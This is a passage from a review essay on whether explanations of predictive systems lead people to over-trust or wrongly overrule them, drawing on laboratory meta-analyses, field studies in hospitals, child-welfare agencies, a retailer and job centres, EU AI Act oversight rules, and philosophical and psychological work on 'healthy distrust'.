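The pooled studies include examples of this problem. The largest benefit in Schemmer and colleagues' comparison of explained and unexplained advice, an effect of 1.36, came from an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on choosing insulin doses. That experiment compared only about 15 people who saw similar examples with about as many who saw only the advice. The explanations also made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. In an experiment by Carton and colleagues on abusive online comments, explanations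 hardly changed accuracy, but they led people to miss more abusive comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones.

Meta-analysts could learn more even from accuracy figures if they knew how often each system was right. If explanations persuade people indiscriminately, making them more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong, they should have no effect on accuracy when the system is right half the time and should help more as the system improves. If explanations mainly help people reject mistakes, the benefit should be largest when mistakes are common. Haag could not test whether the system's accuracy mattered, because too many studies did not report such details or were too similar to one another. Many experiments deliberately use systems that are often wrong, so indiscriminate persuasion would produce an average effect close to zero in them.

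Better evidence would require studies to record, for each decision, the person's first answer, the system's advice, the person's final answer and the correct answer. Researchers could then calculate two rates that Raees and Papangelis describe in their review. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the system's answer when it is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the system's advice is wrong. An explanation that merely persuades should raise the first rate and lower the second, while one that helps people judge the advice should raise at least one rate without lowering the other.

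Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. They list feature-based and example-based explanations among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance, but this summarizes a handful of studies and is not a pooled estimate. Twenty of the 22 experiments used participants without expertise in the task. Berger and colleagues found few public datasets with results for individual decisions and called on researchers to share such data.

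Researchers would need to assign explanations at random and record both trust ratings and decisions from the same people to test for over-trust directly. If an explanation raised trust and lowered relative self-reliance without any improvement in the system's accuracy, the added trust would be hard to justify.

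## People at work with deployed systems

Unlike most volunteers in experiments, people who use a predictive system at work know the task, answer for their decisions and often have information that the system lacks. This could make over-trust rarer at work than in the laboratory. But they are also busy and have managers to satisfy, which could make it more common. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) points out that most research on how people decide with AI consists of isolated trials, in laboratories or on crowdsourcing sites. Such trials leave out the time limits, shortages and organisational pressures that shape real decisions.

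### Data scientists and their own tools

Data scientists use explanations to check a model before anyone else relies on it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations could mislead data scientists at a large technology company. They interviewed six about the problems they commonly meet, then built those problems into US census data. They trained a model on the data to predict who had a high income, and watched 11 data scientists examine it. Five used SHAP. The other six used charts of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate score for each feature, so a reader can see the whole model as a series of curves.

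To plant one of the faults, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as poorly designed software might when it fills in missing values. The model's predictions jumped at that age. One participant saw the jump on the chart and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might not fit current incomes | 10 of 11 |
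| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Many ages had been replaced with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education appeared twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

The test was lenient, since participants answered a question about each problem area and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing the problem. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were popular and anyone could inspect them, which is a reason to think someone else has checked them.

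Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists with the same data and tools. About half saw scrambled charts, which showed the least important features as the most important and vice versa. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion and no less willing to deploy it. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. One person who saw scrambled charts wrote that it made sense for a married, white, college-educated employee to have a high income.

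Every participant had a tool, so the study can't show that explanations made data scientists more trusting. Some participants justified their ratings with the model's performance figures or their own experience instead. The task was also an exercise rather than work for a real customer. The result is still some evidence against the view that over-trust is a problem of untrained users. In a later paper, Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which practitioners and lay people misused or over-trusted such tools.

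### Clinicians who follow part of the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to make decisions about real sepsis cases with help from a system that recommended treatments. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the system, but they did not always follow its recommendations. Some ignored the system and some trusted it. Often they followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For example, a clinician might give the recommended drug but wait an hour before giving more fluid.

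An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" can't record this behaviour. The behaviour is also hard to score, because doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis and a patient can die after the best possible decision. The study therefore supports the laboratory finding that explanations raise stated trust, but doesn't show whether the added trust was a mistake.

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists using AI tools that were already part of their work in three departments of a large US hospital. The departments assessed breast cancer, lung cancer and the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first opinion and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Only the radiologists in the lung cancer department consistently used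 the results in their final judgements. They worked out for themselves how the tool's finding might relate to what they could see in the scan. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the tools contributed little.

In these workplaces, the main danger of an unexplained output was that experts would disregard it. This is the strongest case for explanations from workplaces, because a radiologist who can't tell why a tool disagrees with her can't learn from it. But the departments differed in their tasks, tools and routines, and observing working habits can't establish whether the lung specialists became more accurate. The lung specialists also engaged with an opaque tool, so they didn't need an explanation to do so.

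### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

When someone in the United States reports suspected child abuse by telephone, a screener decides whether the agency should investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an agency that gave its screeners a tool to score the risk in each case. The tool sometimes miscalculated information about a family's history, so screeners saw wrong scores. This unplanned error let the researchers compare the scores on the screen with the ones the tool should have shown.

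Screeners changed their behaviour when the agency introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. They were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, this was likely because screeners could look up the family's correct history in the agency's records. They also sent low-scoring cases for investigation when their experience or other information gave them cause for concern.

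This is some of the best evidence that people at work can tell right outputs from wrong ones, and they did it with only a score and no explanation. However, "wrong" here means different from the score that a working tool would have shown. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to whether a particular child is in danger, and the comparison doesn't cover errors of that kind.

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed child-welfare workers to find out how they decided when to rely on such a tool, and reported the results in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They identified four influences:

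- Workers knew things that the tool did not, such as details from the call itself.
- They had beliefs about what the tool was good and bad at compared with themselves.
- The agency put pressure on them over how they used it.
- They knew that the tool was predicting something other than what they had to decide. It forecast events over a long period, while a screener has to judge whether a child is safe now.

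The first and last of these help explain why the results differ from those of most laboratory experiments. A volunteer who predicts apartment prices or loan defaults usually sees the same facts as the system, or fewer, and so has no independent way to check its prediction. A screener can check the system's answer against information in the agency's files, whereas Fok and Weld want explanations to make such checks possible. The third influence has the opposite effect, because staff learn to agree with the system when the agency questions every override.

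MIT LIDS's *Making machine learning more useful to high stakes decision makers* quotes a researcher who found that child-welfare specialists were less interested in how a model worked than in why its prediction differed from their intuition. Wanting that explanation is reasonable, but explanations most easily misled Khanna and colleagues' medical students when the students disagreed with the system.

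### Overruling a model that seems easy to understand

Employees at a fashion company trusted a model too little when they could understand it. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment, described in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, with the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. A shop that gets too few handbags runs out and loses sales, while extra handbags sit on the shelf in one shop as another runs out. Sara Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT's business school, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

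For half of the decisions, employees received a recommendation from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received one from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and data on promotions and holidays, and its rules were much harder to understand. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with employees' initial judgments, and employees could overrule either one.

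When employees felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model, and their decisions turned out better. According to Brown, overruling the simple model led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue, even where the two models performed about equally well. So the employees weren't just recognising that the simple model was worse.

The researchers then held 31 interviews with ten decision-makers, two managers and two developers. They concluded that employees had engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting". When a recommendation surprised them, employees looked for the cause, made up a story connecting the model's inputs to its output, and corrected the supposed mistake.

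An invented case shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a shop sold four, six and ten of a handbag over the last three weeks, and the model gives these weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. Its forecast is

0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.6 bags.

An employee who had expected to send five can see that last week's ten sales are driving the forecast. She decides that a coach party must have passed through, and sends five. She could be right, but she could find a story to explain almost any unusual week, and understanding the arithmetic doesn't help her judge whether the story is true. With the opaque model, she can't so easily find a figure to explain away.

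These employees trusted their own judgment over the system's, although laboratory tests, in which people overrated their understanding of a model, might have suggested that they would defer to it. An explanation can therefore make people too confident in the system or in themselves, and overconfidence in themselves leads them to reject correct outputs. Which of these happens may depend on what the explanation offers. A list of symptoms that supports a diagnosis gives people a reason to accept it, while a visible formula shows a knowledgeable person exactly where to intervene.

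The two models differed in more than interpretability. They used different data, and employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque one. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing" and attribute the higher acceptance to its combination with the model's opacity, but the experiment can't separate the two causes. If the same colleagues had endorsed the simple model, employees might have overruled it less. A company could also use respected colleagues' endorsement to win acceptance of a bad model, since it would be just as reassuring.

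### Explained risk scores in job centres

A field experiment in a European public employment service comes closer to isolating the effect of an explanation, because all the counsellors received predictions from the same model. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that rated newly unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year as low, medium or high. From October 2019 to June 2020, 77 counsellors in three job centres saw the rating and the score behind it. Another 79, in three other centres chosen at random, also saw the six features that SHAP ranked as most important. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

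The counsellors and the model disagreed about college education. The model tended to treat it as a sign of higher risk, while counsellors often lowered the rating of graduates. Wan and colleagues asked what happened when college education appeared among the reasons for a high-risk rating. They analysed 5,728 such ratings, and their regression estimates add up to the following differences in accuracy between counsellors who saw explanations and counsellors who did not:

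| What the counsellor did with the high-risk rating | College education not among the reasons | College education among the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | −3.5 points | −13.9 points |
| Kept the rating | −2.4 points | −7.3 points |
| Changed the rating | +2.3 points | −19.2 points |

The largest loss came when counsellors saw a reason they disagreed with and changed the rating. As at the fashion company, people used an explanation to find something to correct, and changed things that were right. Wan and colleagues suggest that the disputed reason also drew attention away from the rest of the person's file. Counsellors who kept the rating in these cases felt about 0.17 points more confident on a five-point scale than those without an explanation, but were no more accurate.

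*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the experiment, examined the opposite situation, in which the explanation agreed with the counsellor. It identified the features that most influenced counsellors' assessments and counted how many of them appeared in each explanation. Seeing an explanation raised confidence by 0.28 points more when at least four of the features matched than when none did. This confidence is hard to justify, because an explanation that mentions age shows only that age affected the model's output. A counsellor who already believes that age matters may take it as independent evidence about the world. But the researchers inferred counsellors' beliefs from assessments the counsellors made after seeing the model's rating, so some of those beliefs may have come from the model.

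The accuracy results need at least as much caution. Each group had only three centres, so differences between local job markets could produce a gap of a few points, although it is harder to see why they would affect mainly graduates. Many of these people were also looking for work during the first year of the pandemic, when a degree may have offered less protection than counsellors were used to. Wan and colleagues accept that in other circumstances a counsellor's beliefs could include useful information that the model lacks.

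Members of the same team had reached a milder conclusion in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), which found that explanations slightly raised confidence and barely affected the quality of decisions. Both findings can be true if explanations did harm mainly in one kind of case. The earlier finding also fits the pooled laboratory results better, since both show a little more confidence and hardly any change in accuracy.

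More recent research on job centres examines the wish to avoid blame, a motive that laboratory experiments rarely include. In a working paper presented at conferences in 2025 and 2026, John Körtner and his co-authors study how caseworkers respond to predictions of how long a person will stay unemployed. They propose that everyone uses the prediction to judge how difficult a case should be, so a caseworker looks bad if a person takes longer than predicted to find a job, and shifts effort to avoid the blame. The paper shows why behaviour at work is an uncertain guide to trust, though it does not study explanations. An employee may act on a prediction she doesn't believe because she will have to justify the outcome.

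### Missing answers

Researchers who study people at work often can't tell whether a decision was right. If a hotline screener closes a case, nobody visits the family, and the agency learns of any harm to the child only if someone calls again. Its files therefore include unnecessary investigations but leave out many of the dangers that screeners missed, which makes caution look worse than it is. Banks likewise can't tell whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Even in the job centres, where the researchers could follow everyone, a counsellor who took a high-risk rating seriously might have arranged training that helped the person find a job, and the accurate rating would then look like a false alarm in the records.

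Organisations also rarely assign explanations at random. They buy a system with or without explanations, and often introduce new software, training and rules at the same time. The evidence from the radiologists' departments and the child-welfare agency therefore shows how people behave with a particular system in a particular place, but not how they would have behaved with different explanations. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation, but they don't show how people behave at work. In both kinds of evidence, explanations raise confidence more readily than they improve decisions. Volunteers mostly used that confidence to accept the system's answer, but some employees used it to overrule the system.

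### What European law assumes

Legislators had to decide what to require of such systems before most of this evidence existed. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency you can trust*, trace this right to the idea of informed consent, in which an independent person weighs the information and chooses. They object that people differ greatly in their ability to use such information, and that the law relies on the person affected to understand the risks and challenge a decision. Lawyers also disagreed about whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation.

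The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and public benefits. Three of its articles bear on over-trust:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its known limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps to explain its output.
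- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.
- Article 86 gives a person whom a decision seriously affects the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it and of the main elements of the decision.

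Article 13 assumes that people with the right information will rely on a system appropriately. Its demand for accuracy figures and limitations is well founded, because these help users judge when to doubt an output, but its reference to explanations has less support. Article 14 is unusual in naming the bias, but it requires awareness, and people can know that they tend to over-rely on software without noticing when they are doing it. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues watched would probably have agreed that charts can mislead, yet they over-trusted the charts they were given.

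The explanation in Article 86 goes to the person affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant, rather than to the person using the system. A loan officer who sees hundreds of applications has little reason to dispute any of them, but an applicant knows her own income and has good reason to check. If the explanation mentions a debt that she repaid years ago, she can prove that it is wrong. An explanation may therefore be more useful to her than to the officer, although it could also persuade her that an unjust refusal was fair. The field studies described here all concern the people who use systems, so they can't show which happens more often.

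Evidence about the Act itself will take time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

### Whether people can do what the law asks

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks people can't provide the oversight that such rules depend on. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms. He argued that people are poor at judging an algorithm's quality and at deciding when to override it. He also argued that the policies give governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms. If something goes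 wrong, the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Some of the evidence for the first objection comes from Green's own experiments. He and Yiling Chen had earlier asked volunteers to make predictions with the help of a risk assessment. The volunteers could not judge how accurate the assessment or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the assessment more when it performed better. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public could review the agency's case before the system went into use.

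The hotline screeners are the best evidence against the claim that people lack the ability. They followed the tool less when its score was wrong, and they did so during ordinary work, with calls waiting. Unlike Green and Chen's volunteers, they had access to the correct records, experience of similar cases and permission to disagree. A defender of the AI Act can add that the Act tries to secure these conditions. Article 14 puts duties on the people who design the system, and Article 26 requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

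This reply works against the general claim but not against Green's proposal. People can follow wrong scores less often than right ones and still follow many wrong ones. An official who decides on benefits using only the facts the system has already processed is in much the same position as the volunteers. Giving her a list of the system's reasons would satisfy a demand for transparency, but she would still have nothing to check those reasons against. An agency could test whether she catches the system's mistakes on past cases with known outcomes, before anyone's benefits depend on the system.

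## The argument for cultivating distrust

Someone who oversees a predictive system can catch its mistakes only if she expects it to make some. For this reason, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, suggest that human oversight may require a degree of distrust. They also argue that distrust can be the right attitude even towards a system that meets every technical requirement, and that society should sometimes encourage distrust instead of treating it as an obstacle to the use of AI.

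Cultivating distrust goes against a long habit of praising trust. Paaßen and colleagues draw on the German historian Ute Frevert, who calls trust an "obsession of modernity". In the 18th century Germans spoke mostly of trusting God. They later extended the word to family and friends, and in the 20th century to employers, politicians and businesses. The word kept its warm associations, and distrust came to look like a defect. Paaßen and colleagues chose the phrase "healthy distrust" partly to counter this view, and they admit that no psychological definition of distrust matches what they mean.

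### A certified score that customers distrust

Their main example is a health insurer whose software estimates each customer's risk of a wide range of illnesses. The insurer uses the score to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified the software against all kinds of requirements. Paaßen and colleagues argue that a customer could still be justified in distrusting it, for any of three reasons:

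- The insurer would profit from overestimating risks, even if it doesn't actually do so.
- The customer can't see how the software arrives at her score.
- Perhaps a machine should never make such a serious decision.

The first reason justifies inspecting the scores, but it is much weaker once independent inspectors have found nothing wrong with them. The second applies to most things people sensibly rely on, including medicines. The example is most persuasive on the third reason, which does not depend on errors, because a customer may have most to fear from an accurate score. If the software correctly identifies her as likely to develop diabetes, the insurer charges her more, and her complaint is about that use of the prediction.

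Jacovi and colleagues could describe this case without a new concept. On their account, trust always concerns a particular contract, and software that fulfils a contract to predict accurately may break one to treat sick people fairly. Paaßen and colleagues add a warning about checklists. Official requirements for trustworthy AI mostly describe how organisations should design, train and use a system, and anyone who meets them may then expect people to trust the result. But a customer's distrust concerns how a particular organisation uses a system on particular people. If a doctor used the same score to offer her patients early screening, they would have much less reason to distrust it.

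### Risk and danger

The customer's position also differs from the insurer's in a way that the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described in 1990. He called possible damage a risk if it might result from a person's own decision, and a danger if it comes from outside. A 16th-century sailor who knows about pirates and chooses to cross the Atlantic takes the risk of capture. A slave on the same ship is in just as much danger, but he takes no risk because he didn't choose to sail.

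Knowledge and technology can turn dangers into risks. Getting wet was a danger before anyone had umbrellas, but now a person who leaves hers at home takes a risk. Often, though, only some people get to decide. A government that runs a nuclear power station takes a risk, while the people who live nearby face a danger. The same is true of a doctor who follows a sepsis system and the patient she treats.

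Luhmann thought that trust makes sense only where someone chooses to take a risk. People who face a danger they did not choose can at most be confident that things will turn out well. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that expecting people to trust a system that scores them is meaningless, since they have no decision to make about it. As citizens, they can criticise the institutions that use it.

If trust makes no sense without a decision, distrust might not either, yet the insurance example is about a customer who justifiably distrusts a score she can't avoid. Paaßen and colleagues can resolve this conflict only if distrust isn't the opposite of trust, which they believe for separate reasons.

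The distinction still has a practical use. A customer who can switch to an insurer that doesn't use the score, or appeal to a person with the power to change it, has a choice to make, so part of the danger has become a risk. Improving the software would not have that effect. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act helps in this way only if the person who receives it can then do something about the decision.

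### Distrust as a check on power

The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy draws on the writings of Martin Luther King Jr. to argue that this kind of criticism is valuable in a democracy, though she does not discuss software. As Matthes (2015) explains in *On the Democratic Value of Distrust*, she defines distrust as the confident belief that a person, group or institution "will not act justly or as justice requires". King and his supporters believed this of the American government and of many white citizens, which led them to act. Krishnamurthy compares such distrust to the checks and balances that James Madison wanted in the US constitution, because it protects people against tyranny.

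Matthes agrees that distrust had this value for the civil rights movement, but doubts that a belief is enough to explain it. People can be certain that an institution is unjust and still depend on it, which is likely to lead to apathy. He prefers the account of another philosopher, Katherine Hawley, and would add resentment to it. For Hawley, distrusting someone means believing that they have a commitment to do something but not relying on them to do it. Jason D'Cruz's chapter *Trust and Distrust* gives the example of colleagues who never committed to bringing champagne to work. It would be inappropriate either to trust or to distrust them to bring it.

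Matthes uses the condition about commitments to distinguish King's distrust from a racist's. The government and the police were committed to treating everyone equally under the law, and King was right not to count on them to do so. White citizens who resented other white people for failing to favour them had no grounds for distrust, because nobody was committed to favouring them.

Matthes also thinks that distrust is more than a useful tool, because keeping a wary eye on elected representatives is part of what it means for a democracy to work well, whether or not it prevents a particular abuse. Usefulness alone would not make distrust a democratic value, since police brutality also helped to mobilise the civil rights movement and is not a democratic value.

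Hawley's condition is useful for thinking about the insurer because the company and its regulator have made commitments, even though the software has not. A customer can ask what the company and regulator committed to do and whether they are doing it. The condition doesn't fit perfectly, since a customer with no alternative must keep relying on a company she distrusts. Matthes's worry about apathy also applies to her.

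Distrust can also serve the powerful. *Distrust Privilege and the Quest for Invulnerability* (2023), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, calls distrust morally ambivalent. Distrust "from the bottom" is a justified response to a history of subjugation, while distrust "from the top" helps those in charge stay there. A benefits agency that scores every claimant for fraud is itself showing distrust. *Skepticism* (2023), an article on distrust as a virtue, notes that people may need distrust and still be harmed by it. A patient who avoids a hospital that has mistreated people like her may escape further mistreatment but go without care she needs.

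When a face recognition system works badly for people with darker skin, white users may never notice how much they take for granted. The people it fails notice at once, but they often can't act on what they know because an employer or a welfare office requires them to use the system. Paaßen and colleagues therefore call healthy distrust a limited option and say regulation may have to do what individuals can't.

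The political argument gives journalists, auditors and courts good reason to keep questioning the organisations that use predictive systems, but it doesn't give a doctor any reason to doubt the diagnosis a system shows her.

### Whether distrust is more than a lack of trust

In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) argue for cultivating distrust. Researchers often say that users should have appropriate trust, but Peters and Visser find the phrase ambiguous. When trust would be inappropriate, a user might either not trust the output or actively distrust it. They think the difference matters because lowering trust makes people rely less on every output. Preventing only over-trust means rejecting wrong outputs while still relying on correct ones, and to do that, people need to look for reasons against the system's output.

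Someone can lack trust in a sepsis system without distrusting it, for example because they have never heard of it. Philosophers call trust and distrust contraries, D'Cruz explains, with a neutral attitude of waiting to see between them. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, go further, proposing that people can trust and distrust the same party at the same time. As Peters and Visser describe this account, trust depends on expecting the other party to do good, and distrust on expecting it to do harm. Low trust appears as a lack of hope or confidence, and high distrust as vigilance and wariness. When trust and distrust are both high, people pursue the opportunities a relationship offers while continually watching for trouble. A doctor who consults the sepsis system on every shift, and reads every alarm with its past mistakes in mind, fits this description.

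The usual questionnaire for measuring trust in automation provides some evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions. Five of its 12 statements concern distrust, and researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add everything up, as if distrust were the opposite of trust. When Spain and colleagues analysed people's answers, they found better support for two related factors than for one. But people tend to answer negative statements differently from positive ones on almost any subject, so the second factor may partly reflect the wording. Peters and Visser themselves report a complaint that research on the two-dimensional view has mostly repeated common sense instead of testing it.

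Many examples of trust and distrust together also involve trust in one thing and distrust of another. Paaßen and colleagues say it is appropriate to trust a system with the tasks its developers trained it for and to distrust it with others. That is sensible, but it requires only one scale, applied to each task separately. The wary doctor is a better example because her trust and her vigilance concern the same alarms.

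Peters and Visser also think the distinction is useful in experiments. Suppose a new feature helps people find a chatbot's errors. Their trust might fall because they see more errors, stay the same because only their distrust has changed, or rise because they can now confirm the answers that are right. Measuring trust alone would therefore tell researchers little about whether the feature worked, so Peters and Visser recommend measuring distrust as well. This would help explain the result, but counting how often people accept right and wrong answers would test the feature more directly.

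### Experiments on a distrustful state of mind

Psychologists have tested whether distrust changes how people think, mostly in tasks unrelated to predictive systems. *Encoding under Trust and Distrust* (Schul, Mayo and Burnstein, 2004) reports three experiments on the associations that a word brings to mind. When a word appeared next to a signal of trust, people found related words easier to process, so that "dark" prompted "night". Next to a signal of distrust, "dark" prompted "light" instead. The signals had no meaningful connection with the words. Distrustful people seem to consider automatically what would follow if a message were false.

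The same researchers then asked when this habit is useful. In *The value of distrust* (Schul, Mayo and Burnstein, 2008), they predicted that trusting people would do better in normal environments, where routine ways of thinking work, and that distrustful people would do better in unusual ones. They put people into one state or the other with a preliminary task, then gave them a problem with a hidden rule:

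1. In the first experiment, people predicted an outcome from two scores and learned after each attempt what the outcome was. Under the routine rule, both scores raised the outcome. Under the unusual rule, one raised it and the other lowered it, as if more motivated applicants did better at a job but more educated ones did worse.
2. In the second, the outcome depended either on the higher of the two scores, which the researchers considered the routine rule, or on the lower.
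3. In the third, people studied either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy face, then solved arithmetic puzzles made of matchsticks.

Distrust made people more sensitive to rules they didn't expect, and later research found a similar benefit in a reasoning problem devised by Peter Wason. People are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule, and try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and propose sets that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. These sets also obey the real rule, so people never find out that any increasing numbers would do. *Dispositional and situated social distrust improves performance on the Wason rule discovery task* (Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz, 2014) found that people did better when they were distrustful, whether by disposition or because of the situation. To solve the problem, people have to propose a set that they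 expect to break the rule they guessed, which is also a good way to test a diagnosis.

These results suggest that distrust could help people notice the cases a system gets wrong, which are often unusual. But they also suggest that distrust could be a disadvantage in the other cases. If a system is right 95% of the time, a frame of mind suited to exceptions is the wrong one for 19 outputs in 20. The distrust in these experiments was also unwarranted, even though it was useful, because it came from a face or a symbol that had no bearing on the problem. A doctor made uneasy by an untrustworthy face in the waiting room would have no better reason to doubt a diagnosis than before.

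Ruth Mayo, who took part in all this research, has since become more doubtful about recommending distrust. In her review *Trust or distrust?* (Mayo, 2024), she accepts that it counteracts the truth bias, people's tendency to accept whatever they hear. But distrustful people also reject true information, and in looking for an alternative they may settle on a false one. For example, someone who disbelieves an accurate news report may turn to a false account of what happened.

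*Trust or Distrust?* (2023), the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's summary of Mayo's review, describes the "Cartesian mindset" that she recommends instead of distrust. It is named after the philosopher René Descartes, who set out to question everything he thought he knew. People in this state ask whether a claim is accurate before they accept or reject it. In signal detection terms, distrust mainly makes people more likely to reject claims, whereas the Cartesian mindset is supposed to make them better at telling true claims from false ones.

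Paaßen and colleagues point to a limitation that Mayo acknowledges. Pausing to consider whether a claim is accurate helps only people who know enough to judge it, and people often turn to AI because they don't. Suspending judgement about a legal answer, for example, doesn't help a lay person find out whether it is right. Paaßen and colleagues also object to treating distrust as a state of mind, because that makes a social problem look like a personal one.

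### Whether calibrated trust is enough

Most researchers on automation have a different ideal, which they usually call calibrated trust. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces it to Bonnie Muir's 1987 work and defines it as trust that corresponds exactly with what a system can do. Lee and See's review made it the standard goal for designers. Someone with calibrated trust avoids both misuse and disuse.

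Warranted distrust seems at first to add nothing to calibrated trust, which already includes distrusting a system where it is unreliable. If a system is right for 95% of adults and 60% of children, a doctor with calibrated trust relies on it for adults and is wary of it for children. She can also rely on it partly, because reliance on automation is usually a matter of degree, as Lee and See note.

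But calibrated trust is a result, and people still need a way to reach it. The doctor won't discover that the system is worse with children unless she looks for its mistakes. A conference abstract by Peters, *Assessing visual attention when distrusting AI decisions*, defines healthy distrust as a temporary state of increased attention to a decision that may be inadequate. By this definition, distrust is one way to calibrate trust rather than a competing ideal, and it should come and go as the evidence changes.

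Paaßen and colleagues define healthy distrust much more broadly, as a careful or negative stance towards the way an organisation uses an AI system. It is partly rational and partly emotional, and it can begin as a sense that something isn't right. It goes beyond calibration as Kraus and colleagues define it, because it can be appropriate even when the system's abilities are not in doubt. The gap is smaller in the wider literature on automation, which also treats a system's purpose as a factor in trust. A customer who fully considered the insurer's purposes when deciding how much to trust it would already be wary.

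If a definition of distrust includes vague unease, we need a way to tell healthy distrust from unhealthy. Paaßen and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that people can doubt anything but not everything at once. Whoever distrusts one thing is trusting another, so we can judge distrust by what it relies on. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis because it conflicts with her experience is trusting that experience. A computer scientist with no medical training might also doubt it because he recognises a flaw in the scan that could have caused the software to make a mistake. Both have grounds for distrust that relate to what the system does.

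This test is sensible but too easy to pass. The employees who overruled the fashion company's simple model relied on years of experience with handbags, and the counsellors who changed high-risk ratings relied on what they knew about graduates. Their doubts had reasonable grounds but still made their decisions worse. People also need to know how often such doubts turn out to be right before they can judge whether to act on them.

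### How good a doubt has to be

In the simplest case, a decision has two possible answers, both kinds of mistake cost the same, and the user overrides the system whenever she doubts it. Let *p* be the system's accuracy, *u* the chance that she doubts an output that is wrong, and *v* the chance that she doubts one that is right. Overriding corrects a share (1 − *p*)*u* of all decisions and spoils a share *pv*. It therefore improves her results only if

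*u*/*v* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

Overriding the system helps only if the system is more likely to be wrong than right when she doubts it. If the system is right 80% of the time, this requires her to be more than 4 times as likely to doubt it when it is wrong as when it is right. If it is right 98% of the time, she must be more than 49 times as likely.

A user who doubts 60% of wrong outputs and 12% of right ones, a ratio of 5, has good judgement by the standards of most experiments. Over 1,000 decisions with the 80% system, she corrects 120 mistakes and introduces 96, which raises accuracy to 82.4%. With the 98% system, the same rates of doubt correct 12 mistakes and introduce about 118, and accuracy falls to 87.4%. Her judgement is no worse with the second system, but she has many more right outputs to doubt and very few wrong ones.

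The rule also implies that disagreement alone justifies an override only for a user who is more accurate than the system. Suppose she doubts the system whenever it disagrees with her own answer, and she is right a share *h* of the time, whether or not the system is right. When the system is wrong, she disagrees with it if she is right, so *u* = *h*. When it is right, she disagrees if she is wrong, so *v* = 1 − *h*. Her doubts then meet the test only if *h* is greater than *p*, the system's accuracy.

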